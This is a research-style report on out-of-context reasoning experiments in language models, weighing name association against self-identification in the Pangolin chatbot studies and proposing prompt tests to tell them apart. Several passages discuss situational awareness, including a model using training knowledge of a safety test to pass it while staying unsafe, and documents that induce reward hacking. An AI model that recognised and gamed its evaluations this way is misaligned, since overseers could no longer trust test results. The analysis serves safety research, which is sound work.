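# Self-identification versus name association in out-of-context experiments on language models

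## What the experiments are and what they leave unexplained

Out-of-context reasoning is a language model's use of information that it learned in training and that does not appear in the prompt. One way to study it is to write documents about a fictional chatbot, train a model on them, and then test whether the model starts to behave as the documents describe. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran such tests with seven fictional chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers every question in German. Models sometimes replied in German even though none of the documents about Pangolin contained a German reply.

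Why they did so is unsettled. One explanation is name association, in which the word "Pangolin" in the prompt triggers the behaviour associated with it in training, much as "Eiffel Tower" triggers "Paris". This doesn't involve any belief about who the model is. Another explanation is self-identification, in which the model represents itself as Pangolin and answers in German for that reason. That would require something like a belief about oneself as oneself, which philosophers call a *de se* belief. A German reply to a prompt containing Pangolin's name fits both explanations, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how chatbots are made.

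### How a language model becomes a chatbot

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the process in *The Persona Selection Model*. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. The resulting base model has no settled way of talking and continues whatever text it is given, whether a speech by Barack Obama or a forum quarrel. To do this well, it needs some model of the person speaking, including that person's aims and style. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a base model learns to simulate personas.

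A base model can already work as a rough chatbot if someone gives it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and lets it write the Assistant's next reply. In post-training, developers use many such dialogues to adjust the model's weights so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less often harmful. The result is a chat model, and the Assistant is the character it plays by default.

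Marks and colleagues distinguish the network from the Assistant. The network can write dialogue for a detective or a villain as well as for the Assistant, and the "I" in a chat reply refers to the character. So the phrase "the model takes itself to be Pangolin" is slightly loose. On their view, it is the network's representation of the Assistant that could change, perhaps to include answering in German.

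Finetuning and system prompts are two ways of changing a model's behaviour that matter in the rest of this report. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and it changes the model's weights. A system prompt is text placed before a conversation to tell the model who it is or how to behave. It doesn't change the weights, so a company can put "You are Pangolin" before one conversation and leave it out of the next.

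Berglund and colleagues finetuned base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so they had no default Assistant that could come to count as Pangolin. Later experiments often use chat models, which already have a name and a maker, so it makes more sense to ask who such a model takes itself to be.

### Reasoning from documents outside the prompt

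In one example, an invented company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German. Someone asks how Latent's AI would reply to "What's the weather like today?"

In the in-context version, the prompt contains both facts and the model may write out its steps. Evans's talk slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, list these steps: Latent's AI is Pangolin, which responds in German; the weather is sunny; the German for that is "Es ist sonnig". In the out-of-context version, the two facts appear in separate training documents. The prompt mentions Latent's AI and the weather but not "Pangolin" or "German", and the model must answer straight away. The correct reply is the same, but the model has to recall both facts from training.

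Berglund and colleagues call a harder form of out-of-context reasoning "sophisticated". It occurs when a training document influences the model's response to a prompt, even though the connection between the two texts is not obvious and seeing it requires a real understanding of both. The document counts as an influence if the model would not have given that response had its training data contained neither that document nor another with the same information. This definition excludes plain memorisation. If the finetuning set had contained the weather question addressed to Latent's AI followed by "Es ist sonnig", a model could reproduce the answer without having to connect different texts.

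In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a short primer, Evans (2026) uses a more relaxed definition, in which the model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in its context. Evans notes that other definitions exist. The looser usage, which covers any information learned in training and missing from the prompt, is convenient for chatbot experiments because it includes the simple case. In that case the prompt contains the name "Pangolin", and the model needs only the fact that Pangolin answers in German. Berglund and colleagues call this "1-hop" reasoning. If the prompt instead uses an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant", the model also needs the fact that the alias refers to Pangolin, which makes the task "2-hop".

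The talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2023) offers two possible explanations of where this unseen reasoning happens, which can combine. The model may retrieve the facts one after another while it computes its reply. Or training may already have joined them into a single stored fact, that Latent's AI answers in German, which the model only needs to look up. Neither process leaves written steps, so it is hard to tell whether the model identifies itself as Pangolin or only associates the name with the behavior. A model that reasoned in writing might write "Pangolin would say" or "I am Pangolin", which would give a reader somewhere to start, but here the reader sees only the answer, a German sentence about the weather.

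### From a stated fact to a performed behaviour

The German reply is odd given how the model was trained. A document with the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" trains a model to predict that sentence and others like it. From this, the model would most obviously learn to repeat the fact in English when someone asks about Pangolin. Answering in German is a different skill, because the model has to connect the prompt with the right chatbot, retrieve the fact, and apply a third-person statement to its own reply. Berglund and colleagues describe this as a move from declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) to procedural knowledge (knowing how to do it).

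The researchers also measured recalling a description and acting on it separately, since a model may do the first without the second. A failure to act can have more than one cause. Their Aardvark chatbot responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. A model that gets Zimbabwe wrong may not have learned what Aardvark does, or it may not know the code. Responding in German is an easier test, because GPT-3 had already learned German in pretraining and the documents only had to teach it when to use it.

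These experiments depend on keeping descriptions separate from demonstrations. A description states what a chatbot does, while a demonstration shows the behaviour itself, such as an English question with a German answer. Demonstrations train the behaviour directly, so if a model has seen them, its behaviour is not evidence that it used a stated fact. Berglund and colleagues had another language model rephrase each description hundreds of times ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), then checked by hand that no rephrasing contained an example of the task. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, makes the same distinction for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Its training documents "discuss (but don't demonstrate)" the behaviour. The distinction is harder to maintain in longer texts. For example, a story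 about an AI that turns down a bribe both describes a trait and demonstrates it.

Marks and colleagues explain why a description could change behaviour by treating the Assistant as a character that the network plays. Post-training examples give the network evidence about what the Assistant is like. Declarative statements about the Assistant are also evidence, of the kind the network absorbed throughout pretraining, so they should affect how it plays the part too. Marks and colleagues cite the Pangolin experiment as an example. But their explanation requires the statements to be about the Assistant, and "Pangolin answers in German" is about Pangolin. The central question is whether the link between the two is in the prompt or in the model.

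### Writing documents to order

Most recent work replaces single sentences and their paraphrases with synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that treat some claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Believe It or Not*. They start with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim holds, including background and consequences. A language model proposes types of document (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), then ideas for documents of each type, then writes the documents in full and revises them. The researchers finetune a chat model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-word objective as in pretraining and without formatting the text as conversations between a user and an Assistant.

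The same claim could go into a system prompt, and Slocum and colleagues use that as a comparison. A system prompt puts the claim in the model's context every time, whereas a model trained on documents may or may not recall it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that documents may be better than chat transcripts for teaching facts because the model got used to learning true information from this form of text during pretraining, while chat data mostly teaches it how to use what it knows.

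Apollo Research's *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes a "saliency problem", in which a model states a trained-in fact when asked for it but then works through a task without using it. One remedy is to write documents that resemble the task more closely. For a test on refactoring TypeScript code, the documents would mention refactoring TypeScript code. This may well help by strengthening the association between prompt and document, but it gives the model no new information about who it is, so a success obtained this way may not show self-identification.

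### One question, three prompts

Suppose a chat model has learned from documents that Pangolin answers in German, and someone puts the weather question to it in different ways.

The main prompts in the 2023 experiments referred to the chatbot by name or alias and called for its response. A similar prompt would be "How would Pangolin respond to 'What's the weather like today?'" A German reply shows that the model has information about Pangolin and can use it, but not that it takes itself to be Pangolin. The same model can write a greeting in the manner of Sherlock Holmes, and nobody concludes from this that it takes itself to be Holmes.

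A German reply to "You are Pangolin. What's the weather like today?" would not show that the model identifies as Pangolin, although the "you" makes this prompt look more like a test of identity. The prompt supplies the identity, so the model may be playing a part on request, as it would for Holmes. The prompt also supplies the name, and the word alone might be enough to bring out German. In that case, "My sister saw a pangolin at the zoo. What's the weather like today?" would also make a German reply somewhat more likely. Marks and colleagues accurately summarise the original finding as one about a model "told to respond as Pangolin", but this description does not distinguish between these possibilities.

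A German reply to "What's the weather like today?" would be much more interesting, because the question contains no name to prompt it. But training on thousands of documents about a German-speaking chatbot could make German more likely in general, even when the model isn't drawing on anything about Pangolin. To guard against this sort of leakage, Slocum and colleagues mix in web pages and put a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, so that the model learns to bring up the claim where the tag appears and less readily elsewhere. A sensible control is to train a second model on the same number of documents about a German-speaking character it has no reason to identify with, such as a human hotel clerk, and see whether it also answers in German.

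An English reply to the plain question is only limited evidence against self-identification. A chat model has usually learned in post-training that it is, for example, Claude, made by Anthropic. If it represents itself correctly, it should treat facts about Pangolin as facts about another model and reply in English. The plain question is therefore a fair test only if the model has some reason to think that the documents are about it.

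A version of this also arises with real chat models. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude, then asked them about beliefs and values in two forms, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A model that fully identifies with Claude should give the same answers to both, but one that has only learned a lot about Claude might not.

### What turns on the answer

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from stories about HAL 9000 to research papers on how models might deceive the people who test them. If this text affects a model only when the name of the AI it describes is present, then stories about HAL change what the model writes about HAL but not how it behaves as a chatbot with another name. If the model applies what it reads about AI to itself, the same stories can change its behaviour in any conversation, even one that never mentions AI.

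*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the harmful form of this effect, in which text about badly behaved AIs makes the models trained on it behave worse. Developers would like to use the beneficial form. Post-training cannot demonstrate good conduct in every situation a model will meet, so some developers add a stage of training on documents about how an AI should behave and why, in the hope that the model will apply what it learns to situations that no example covered. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines this as alignment midtraining. It uses pretraining-style documents without the user-and-Assistant format, and it generally comes after pretraining and before the model learns to chat. Anthropic's documents about Claude serve much the same purpose. If their effect depends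 on the name, it should weaken whenever a business builds a product on Claude and gives it another name in the system prompt, which is an ordinary practice.

Berglund and colleagues were originally concerned with whether a model could read about a safety test in training and later use that information to pass the test while remaining unsafe. In a well-designed test, the prompt does not reveal that it is a test or cite the paper that describes it. To exploit the paper, a model would have to recognise that it is the kind of system the paper discusses and that it is taking the test the paper describes. It could not do this just by looking up a name in the prompt.

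Some prompts fall between using a proper name and using no name at all. Tice and colleagues test their models with prompts such as "You are an AI assistant", and their synthetic documents are about AIs in general. "AI" is a more general label than a name like "Pangolin", but it appears in both the prompt and the documents, and that may be enough for name association.

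## Four explanations and what each predicts

A model trained on text about Pangolin may reply in German for at least two reasons besides name association and self-identification. It may predict what Pangolin would say, as it would for any character, or it may adopt German from a character that resembles the one it is playing.

### How the explanations differ

If name association explains the behavior, the word "Pangolin" is enough to trigger it, and the model doesn't need to represent who is speaking. The behavior should then appear about as often whether the prompt calls the model Pangolin, asks what Pangolin would say or mentions that somebody's colleague uses Pangolin.

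Third-party prediction requires more of the model, which has to recognise that the next text is Pangolin's reply, recall that Pangolin answers in German, and write the reply in that language, as it would write Sherlock Holmes's lines in his style. So how the prompt uses the name matters, because a passing mention of Pangolin doesn't call for a reply from Pangolin.

In a chat model, self-identification would change the Assistant's identity, so that it answered as Pangolin even when the prompt didn't ask for a particular character. The belief "I am Pangolin" would belong to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a story, and riskier to attribute them to the network. Under third-party prediction, the network would write Pangolin's responses when asked, but the Assistant's identity would stay the same.

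A prompt such as "You are Pangolin" doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests a related pair of hypotheses and raises the same problem about its own identity prompts.

In transfer by resemblance, the model takes on traits of characters similar to the one it is playing. This requires neither name association nor self-identification. The idea comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026), in which researchers finetuned chat models on short stories about human characters whose names changed from story to story. The Assistant took on some of the characters' habits in ordinary conversations, though it still presented itself as an AI. It took on more from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, but when a system prompt made it dismissive, it took on more from the dismissive characters.

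For Pangolin, the resemblance would be that both it and the Assistant are AI chatbots. This explanation doesn't work well for the original experiment, which had seven chatbots with seven different behaviours. All seven were AI systems, and their descriptions gave the model little else to compare, so resemblance can't explain why the behaviour depends on which name is in the prompt. It is a more plausible explanation when all the documents attribute the same behaviour to AIs.

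### Beliefs about oneself

Self-identification involves a de se belief, which Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, defines as a belief that one would naturally express with the first-person pronoun. The philosopher John Perry gave the standard example in 1979. He described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. After several trips around the counter, Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped and rearranged the sack.

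Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. His behaviour changed when he came to believe "I am making a mess", and it is hard to replace the "I" in that belief with a name or description. He could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and, having forgotten his own name, gone on looking for John Perry. Everyone else in the shop could also have believed that John Perry was making a mess without doing anything about their own carts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) argues more generally that for any name or description without a word like "I", one can construct a version of the story in which Perry believes that the person it picks out is making a mess and keeps walking.

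Berglund and colleagues use a similar case, in which Brad Pitt wakes up with extreme amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. If the story says that Brad Pitt must take daily medication for a serious illness, he won't look for the pills until it occurs to him that he might be this Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model won't act on what it reads in a paper about a safety test if it doesn't recognise itself in the paper.

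More information doesn't necessarily help. Holton (2005) writes in *Indexicals & De Se Attitudes*, "No amount of belief about the world will enable one to locate oneself". Perry describes another amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself without learning who he is. A model that has read 40,000 documents about Pangolin is in a similar position. The biography could help Lingens if it described something he could check, such as the shirt he is wearing, and documents about a chatbot could likewise mention features that a model can recognise in itself. But Lingens and the model would each still have to infer that the description was about them.

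In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) applies this distinction, between referring to oneself and referring to someone who happens to be oneself, to chatbots' reports about their own states. Such a report is evidence about the machine producing it only if "I" refers to that machine.

Some philosophers deny that "I"-beliefs are special. Magidor calls the standard view a myth, and Cappelen and Dever, in *Understanding 'I'*, also criticise the tradition that began with Perry. In their version of the supermarket story, the narrator is looking for Clark Kent and keeps passing Superman. He changes course when he learns that they are the same man, so Perry's puzzle may just be the familiar one about two names for one thing. They also argue that ability can explain differences in action. If Mike's trousers are on fire, Mike and his friend may both want Mike to roll on the ground, but only Mike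 can do it directly. This seems less convincing for the amnesiac, who could always take the pills but starts only when he realises who he is. The dispute doesn't have to be settled here, because a difference in functional role, meaning what causes a state and what it leads to, is enough for self-identification. Even if "I am Pangolin" is just one more way of thinking about Pangolin, a model that thinks of Pangolin in this way would apply the descriptions to its own replies, while a model that doesn't would treat them as facts about another chatbot.

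How a representation is used also matters more than which word it stands for. The philosopher Ruth Millikan imagined creatures who each have a special name for themselves, which they use in all and only their thoughts about themselves. If John Perry were such a creature and his name were "JP", it would function as "I" does for us. A network's representation of the name "Claude" could work like this, so evidence that a name contributes to a behaviour doesn't by itself favour name association. What matters is whether the name leads to the behaviour through a representation of who is speaking. Researchers can look for representations with this sort of role. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of 25 open-weight models internally mark messages that appear in their own role, and that editing the mark can change how a model acts.

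### The missing premise

A model that identifies as Pangolin can reach a German reply by a short inference:

1. Pangolin answers in German.
2. I am Pangolin.
3. So I answer in German.

The documents supply premise 1. The amnesiac lacks premise 2, which a model has to get from the prompt, from training or from its own reasoning. The model must then act on the conclusion, since it could accept that it answers in German and tell the user so in English.

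Name association does not require premise 2, and arguably does not require premise 1 either. It needs only a statistical link between two words, which documents stating that Pangolin *never* answers in German would also create. Training on such documents could test name association, but a German reply might come from a false belief about Pangolin instead of a bare association. *Social Priors* (2026) notes that models finetuned on synthetic documents can adopt claims that the documents mark as false.

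Third-party prediction keeps premise 1 but replaces premise 2 with "The next reply is Pangolin's". Together these imply that the next reply will be in German, and neither the premises nor the conclusion contains "I". Transfer by resemblance uses neither premise. It starts from something like "Chatbots of this sort answer in German", which doesn't mention Pangolin.

Berglund and colleagues wrote premise 2 into some of their training data. Their main setup included 50 demonstrations for each of three auxiliary chatbots, which they did not use in the tests. One demonstration has a prompt identifying the model as Oryx, followed by the reasoning "I am Oryx, so I must respond in French" and then the French reply. A model could learn from this how to get from an assigned identity to a behaviour, but not how to discover its identity, because that is already in the prompt.

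In Berglund and colleagues' alias test, the prompt asks for the reply of "the AI assistant with a 64k context window", which the documents identify as Pangolin. They spell out the inference a model has to make: that assistant is Pangolin, Pangolin speaks German, "So I should respond in German". This inference isn't valid as written, because nothing connects "I" with Pangolin. Adding either "I am Pangolin" or "I am writing Pangolin's reply" would make it valid. The prompt gives the model reason to accept only the second, weaker premise, since it refers to the assistant in the third person and then leaves space for the assistant's answer. So even a perfect score would be compatible with third-party prediction.

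### A formal definition of situational awareness

Berglund and colleagues define situational awareness partly in terms of self-locating, or de se, knowledge. Informally, a situationally aware model knows how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows these things as facts about itself. In Appendix F, they restate this definition in terms of only a model's inputs and outputs.

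Let M(x) be the output of a model M on a prompt x when the model always picks the most likely next word. M *knows* a proposition if it outputs "Yes" to every prompt that asks whether the proposition is true. M is situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

- (i) M knows a set of facts about the development process of models like M.
- (ii) For every prompt from M's training or test data, M knows that the prompt comes from the training data if and only if it does.
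- (iii) For every prompt x, if M knows that ŷ is the output with the highest reward for M, then M(x) = ŷ.

Condition (iii) is knows(argmax R(y | x) = ŷ) ⇒ M(x) = ŷ, where R(y | x) is the reward that M gets for output y on prompt x. It is meant to capture self-location, and it excludes the amnesiac. Suppose that M is Pangolin and gets the most reward for answering the weather question in German. When asked whether Pangolin gets the most reward for answering in German, M says "Yes". But M doesn't know that it is Pangolin, so it answers the weather question in English and fails the condition.

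A purely associative model can still satisfy condition (iii). Suppose training has given M two unrelated habits. It answers "Yes" when asked whether German earns Pangolin the most reward, and it answers weather questions in German because its documents often mentioned German and the weather together. For these prompts, its output is the one it "knows" to be best. This satisfies condition (iii), which doesn't require the knowledge to cause the output. A model that never says "Yes" to a question about reward also satisfies (iii), because the "if" part is then always false.

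The words "for every prompt" make the condition harder for an associative model to meet, since some prompts, including those in safety tests, may give it no cue. The condition is therefore only as demanding as the range of prompts that researchers try.

Condition (iii) also excludes some models that do know who they are. A model may know that it is Pangolin and that German would earn it the most reward, yet answer in English because the user reads only English. It has the self-locating knowledge but isn't trying to maximise reward. Berglund and colleagues offer their formalisation to show that the idea can be formalised, and don't claim that it is especially good. A more direct test would change what the model believes about who it is, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. Varying the prompt is the easiest way to approximate this.

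### Predictions for six tests

The table shows what each explanation, on its own, predicts for a chat model trained on documents about Pangolin and Latent AI. In all but the last row, the prompt is the weather question in English, usually with a sentence in front of it. "German" means the model answers in German clearly more often than a control model trained on similar documents about a German-speaking hotel clerk.

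| Test | Name association | Third-party prediction | Self-identification | Transfer by resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name removed: the question alone | English | English | German | German, if the Assistant is enough like Pangolin |
| Name swapped: "You are Heron." | English | English | German if the model keeps its identity, English if it plays Heron | German |
| Second person: "You are Pangolin." Third person: "My colleague uses Pangolin." | German for both | German for second person only | German for both | German for both |
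| Denial: "You are not Pangolin." | German | English | English if the model accepts the denial | German |
| Alias: "You are Latent AI's assistant." | English, unless one association leads to another | German | German | German |
| Remote consequences: questions about "you", with no name | No effect | No effect | Answers that fit Pangolin | Similar habits, but no change in facts such as who made the model |

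Removing the name separates name association and third-party prediction from self-identification and transfer by resemblance, but it doesn't separate the last two from each other. The format of the question may also matter. Šekrst found that small chat models lost most of their trained self-description without the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. If an identity belongs to the Assistant, it may appear only where the format indicates that the Assistant is replying.

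Swapping the name in the training documents is a cleaner test of self-identification than swapping it in the prompt, because a different name in the prompt contradicts the belief that researchers want to detect. Researchers could train one copy of a chat model on documents about a chatbot with the model's own name, and another copy on the same documents with a different name. If only the first copy changes its behaviour on plain questions, resemblance can't be the explanation, since the two described chatbots differ only in name. Name association could still explain the result if a default system prompt contains the model's name, so the test would have to leave that prompt out.

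The usefulness of comparing second-person and third-person prompts depends on the kind of third-person prompt. Berglund and colleagues used both "You are Pangolin" and "How would Pangolin respond to this?", but both call for Pangolin's own reply. None of the prompt formats they list merely mentions Pangolin and then asks the model something else, which is where name association and third-party prediction predict different results. Their "You are" format also appeared in the training demonstrations for other chatbots, so a better score with it might only reflect familiarity.

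The prompt "You are not Pangolin" tests how crude the association is. Under the simplest form of name association, the "not" makes no difference and the model replies in German. The model could instead have learned a subtler association that holds only when the prompt presents Pangolin as the speaker. But an association that depends on negation, who is speaking and whose reply comes next is hard to distinguish from third-party prediction, and name association is a useful rival explanation only if it makes different predictions.

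The alias test is evidence against a single association between the prompt and the behaviour, because the documents that contained an alias never mentioned the chatbot's task. The model could still be chaining two associations, from "Latent" to "Pangolin" and from "Pangolin" to German. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tests the link in the opposite direction, by giving the model examples of a chatbot's behaviour and checking whether it can name the chatbot.

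Questions about remote consequences are the best way to tell self-identification from transfer by resemblance. In the alias experiment, Pangolin has a 64k context window, so it can read about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Someone could ask the finetuned model, without mentioning any name, whether it can read a 100,000-token report in one go. A model that takes itself to be Pangolin should reply that the report is too long. The other explanations don't predict this answer, because the question contains no name to trigger an association or a prediction of a named character, and resemblance to Pangolin would give the Assistant similar habits without changing its beliefs about its own specifications. A failure would be less informative, because the model may not have absorbed the fact well enough to use it. Checking that would require separate measures of how deeply it holds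 a belief.

### An invented example

Researchers can also vary the name and the identity separately. In this example, which uses invented numbers, four finetuned models each answer 100 everyday questions in English under each of four prompts. The table gives the percentage of replies in German.

| Invented pattern | Identity and name: "You are Pangolin." | Identity only: "You are Latent AI's assistant." | Name only: "My colleague uses Pangolin." | Neither: the question alone |
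|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the name matters | 60 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Only the identity matters | 60 | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither matters | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both matter | 70 | 30 | 20 | 4 |

If telling the model that it is Pangolin has no more effect than mentioning Pangolin in passing, name association is the natural explanation.

If only the identity matters, the result is hard to explain by name association. A chain of associations from "Latent AI" to "Pangolin" to German wouldn't explain it either, because "Pangolin" on its own has no effect. Third-party prediction fits well. So does a form of self-identification that lasts only as long as the prompt, because the prompt supplied premise 2 and the model may have treated it as true.

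If neither matters, the model answers in German by default. A model that had come to identify as Pangolin would do this, but transfer by resemblance and a general leak of German from the training documents both predict the same behavior. The hotel-clerk control would help rule out the leak, and questions about the context window would help distinguish the other two explanations.

A mixed pattern, like the one in the last row, seems the most likely. In that row, the name alone adds 16 points to the 4% baseline, and the identity alone adds 26. If the two effects simply added up, the prompt with both would give 46% German, but it gives 70%. With 100 questions per prompt, the standard error on that 24-point excess is about 8 points, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. Name association could account for the 16 points, but not for the effect of the identity when the name is absent. The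 excess is what we would expect from third-party prediction if the model often fails to connect Latent AI with Pangolin. In that case, the assigned role makes the fact about German relevant, and the name helps the model recall it. The row contains no evidence that the model identifies as Pangolin without being assigned that role, because it answers the plain question in German only 4% of the time.

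## Fictional chatbots: names, paraphrases and aliases

Berglund and colleagues varied how the training documents described each chatbot and how the prompt referred to it. They did not vary a chatbot's name and its identity separately, as the invented example does, but their detailed results are evidence against some explanations. The models are now old. Evans lists the work among the foundational early papers and notes that GPT-3 is much weaker than recent models at reasoning that combines several facts.

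### Repetition and paraphrase

In the first experiment, the finetuning set described each of the seven chatbots in one sentence, repeated 300 times. The researchers finetuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, for up to five passes through this set, so "Pangolin" and "German" could occur together 1,500 times in training. They tested the model on 100 questions per chatbot. Average accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and was lower after five passes than after one. The researchers attributed the difference from the 2% baseline to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

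The second experiment replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, excluding any that lacked required words such as "German". GPT-3 scored 17% after a single pass through these. Adding demonstrations by the three auxiliary chatbots raised the score to 37%, though the demonstrations had no effect when the descriptions were word-for-word copies. The effect did not depend on finetuning only on chatbot documents, since accuracy fell only modestly when ordinary web text made up 80% of the finetuning set.

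The failure of plain repetition counts against the simplest form of name association, in which the link between two words depends only on how often they occur together. If that were how it worked, 1,500 repetitions should have made the link strong. The model probably learned to continue the whole sentence from its opening words, which doesn't help it respond to a prompt about the weather. Paraphrases keep "Pangolin" and "German" but change most of the words around them, so the connection between the two is what the model can reuse across documents.

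However, a name association would also need training on paraphrases to work in new prompts. The benefit of paraphrasing suggests that the model has to learn the fact independently of any one wording, but it doesn't suggest that the model learns the fact as one about itself. "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" is addressed to a customer, and 300 such lines give a model no evidence that it is Pangolin.

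It is also unclear why the paraphrases help. A reader asked about this under *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, the post that announced the work on the forum LessWrong. The researchers replied that they had not tested whether the benefit came from variety itself or from a few especially good sentences. They tentatively guessed that repeating the best 20 or so would work better than using all 300. If those 20 resembled the test prompts, that would favour association as the explanation, whereas if they were the clearest statements of what Pangolin does, it would favour the view that the model uses the fact.

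Another experiment gives better evidence that GPT-3 learned more than which words occur together. Berglund and colleagues wrote two conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots, attributing one to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained an unattributed description that matched one of the two. They then asked the model what the other 20 did. When TechNews had been right about 75% of the 40, the model gave TechNews's version for 92% of the 20. When the two sources were equally reliable, it gave TechNews's version 60% of the time.

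Each of those 20 names had appeared with both behaviours, so a simple association between name and behaviour can't explain why the model favoured one behaviour. It must also have used information about the source. But the model only had to state what the chatbot did, and the researchers' early attempts to get a model to act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

### Seven very different scores

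The 37% average includes some tasks that GPT-3 performed nearly every time and others that it never performed. The table gives the percentage of correct replies after training on paraphrases and demonstrations, with a prompt beginning "Pangolin is given the input".

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100 | 60 | 76 |
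| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70 | 0 | 51 |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Narwhal | States whether a text is positive or negative | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Pangolin task, the standard example in this line of research, was one of those the models failed. The largest GPT-3 model could write German well enough but did not use it here. It and the smaller GPT-3 models scored zero, and LLaMA-7B scored 9%.

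The prompts for Quokka and Pangolin used the same user questions, such as "How do I file my taxes?" GPT-3 ignored the question and recited Quokka's phrase every time the prompt named Quokka, but it never answered in German when the prompt named Pangolin. Its tendency to answer such questions in ordinary English therefore can't fully explain the failure with Pangolin. A more likely reason is that Quokka's description contains its reply word for word, so the model only has to link a name to a phrase, while Pangolin's description contains no German.

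A commenter on *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs* suggested that the smaller models were "probably just doing word association". The researchers replied that they had repeated the experiment with different tasks, without Quokka, and the second-smallest GPT-3 still did better than the smallest. They took this as a sign of something beyond the simplest association.

But the objection looks right for the original tasks. Without Quokka, the two smallest GPT-3 models average about 2%, the same as the untrained baseline. The second-largest averages about 18% and the largest 25%.

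Those higher scores come mainly from Raccoon and Aardvark and need a different explanation. No document paired Raccoon with a particular antonym, so the model could not have recited the answer and had to work out the antonym of an adjective it had just received. This could still count as name association if the name evokes the idea of an antonym, which then works like an instruction in the prompt. But that involves much more than recalling "Paris" from "Eiffel Tower", and it comes close to predicting what Raccoon would do.

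All the models were better at recalling a description than at acting on it. Berglund and colleagues tested recall with 50 new prompts, and with enough data even the smallest models did as well as the test could measure. In an example from their grading instructions, a model asked whether Australia is a continent replies that "Albatross is programmed to respond with an incorrect 'Yes' or 'No' answer". The reply describes Albatross accurately but doesn't act as Albatross, which would have said "No".

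Some failures to act reflect a lack of skill, since smaller models were also worse at the tasks when the prompt contained explicit instructions, such as "Answer the question in German". But models of every size did better with the instruction in the prompt than with the description in training, so lack of skill doesn't explain all the failures.

### The wording of the prompts

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarises these experiments as prompting a model "as that chatbot". That description fits one of the five main prompt formats. Three others refer to the chatbot in the third person, and the last treats it as a function in a computer program. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the seven chatbots for the four GPT-3 models, from largest to smallest.

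| How the prompt uses the name | Davinci | Curie | Babbage | Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Pangolin, responding to a user in training" | 42 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| "Pangolin is given the input", then the name again before the reply | 37 | 29 | 14 | 10 |
| "How would Pangolin respond to this?" | 34 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| The name once, just before the reply | 29 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Python code that calls a function named Pangolin | 19 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

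The prompt "You are Pangolin" gave the largest model its best score, but only by five points, and for Curie it scored nine points below the best third-person prompt. The second-person prompt was also familiar from the training demonstrations and let the model write out a thought before replying. Given this help, a five-point lead is poor evidence that the model benefits from being told who it is.

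Davinci scored 37% with a third-person prompt that never refers to the model, so most of the effect does not require the model to identify itself as the chatbot. The score was still 19% with the Python prompt, where the model has to predict what a program will print and has no obvious character to identify with.

Name association and third-party prediction both fit these results. In all four models, the prompt that contains the name twice beat the one that contains it just before the reply, as expected if each mention strengthened the association. But that prompt also explains the situation more clearly, which would help a model infer whose reply comes next.

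The researchers also tried starting the prompt with an example of another chatbot following its description, as a hint that the model should do the same. This lowered davinci's score from 34% to 8% on the "How would Pangolin respond" prompt and from 19% to 5% on the Python prompt. Perhaps the other chatbot's behaviour competed with the one the model should have recalled. Base models often copy the pattern of an example in the prompt, so this could happen under either explanation.

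With paraphrases alone, the models scored 17% on a third-person prompt, so that result did not depend on the "I am Oryx" step in the training demonstrations. Adding demonstrations roughly doubled the score. They may have taught the models to reason from an identity through the "I am Oryx" step, or shown them that a document's description of a chatbot is a good guide to how its replies look. Removing that step from the demonstrations and keeping everything else the same would help to decide between these explanations.

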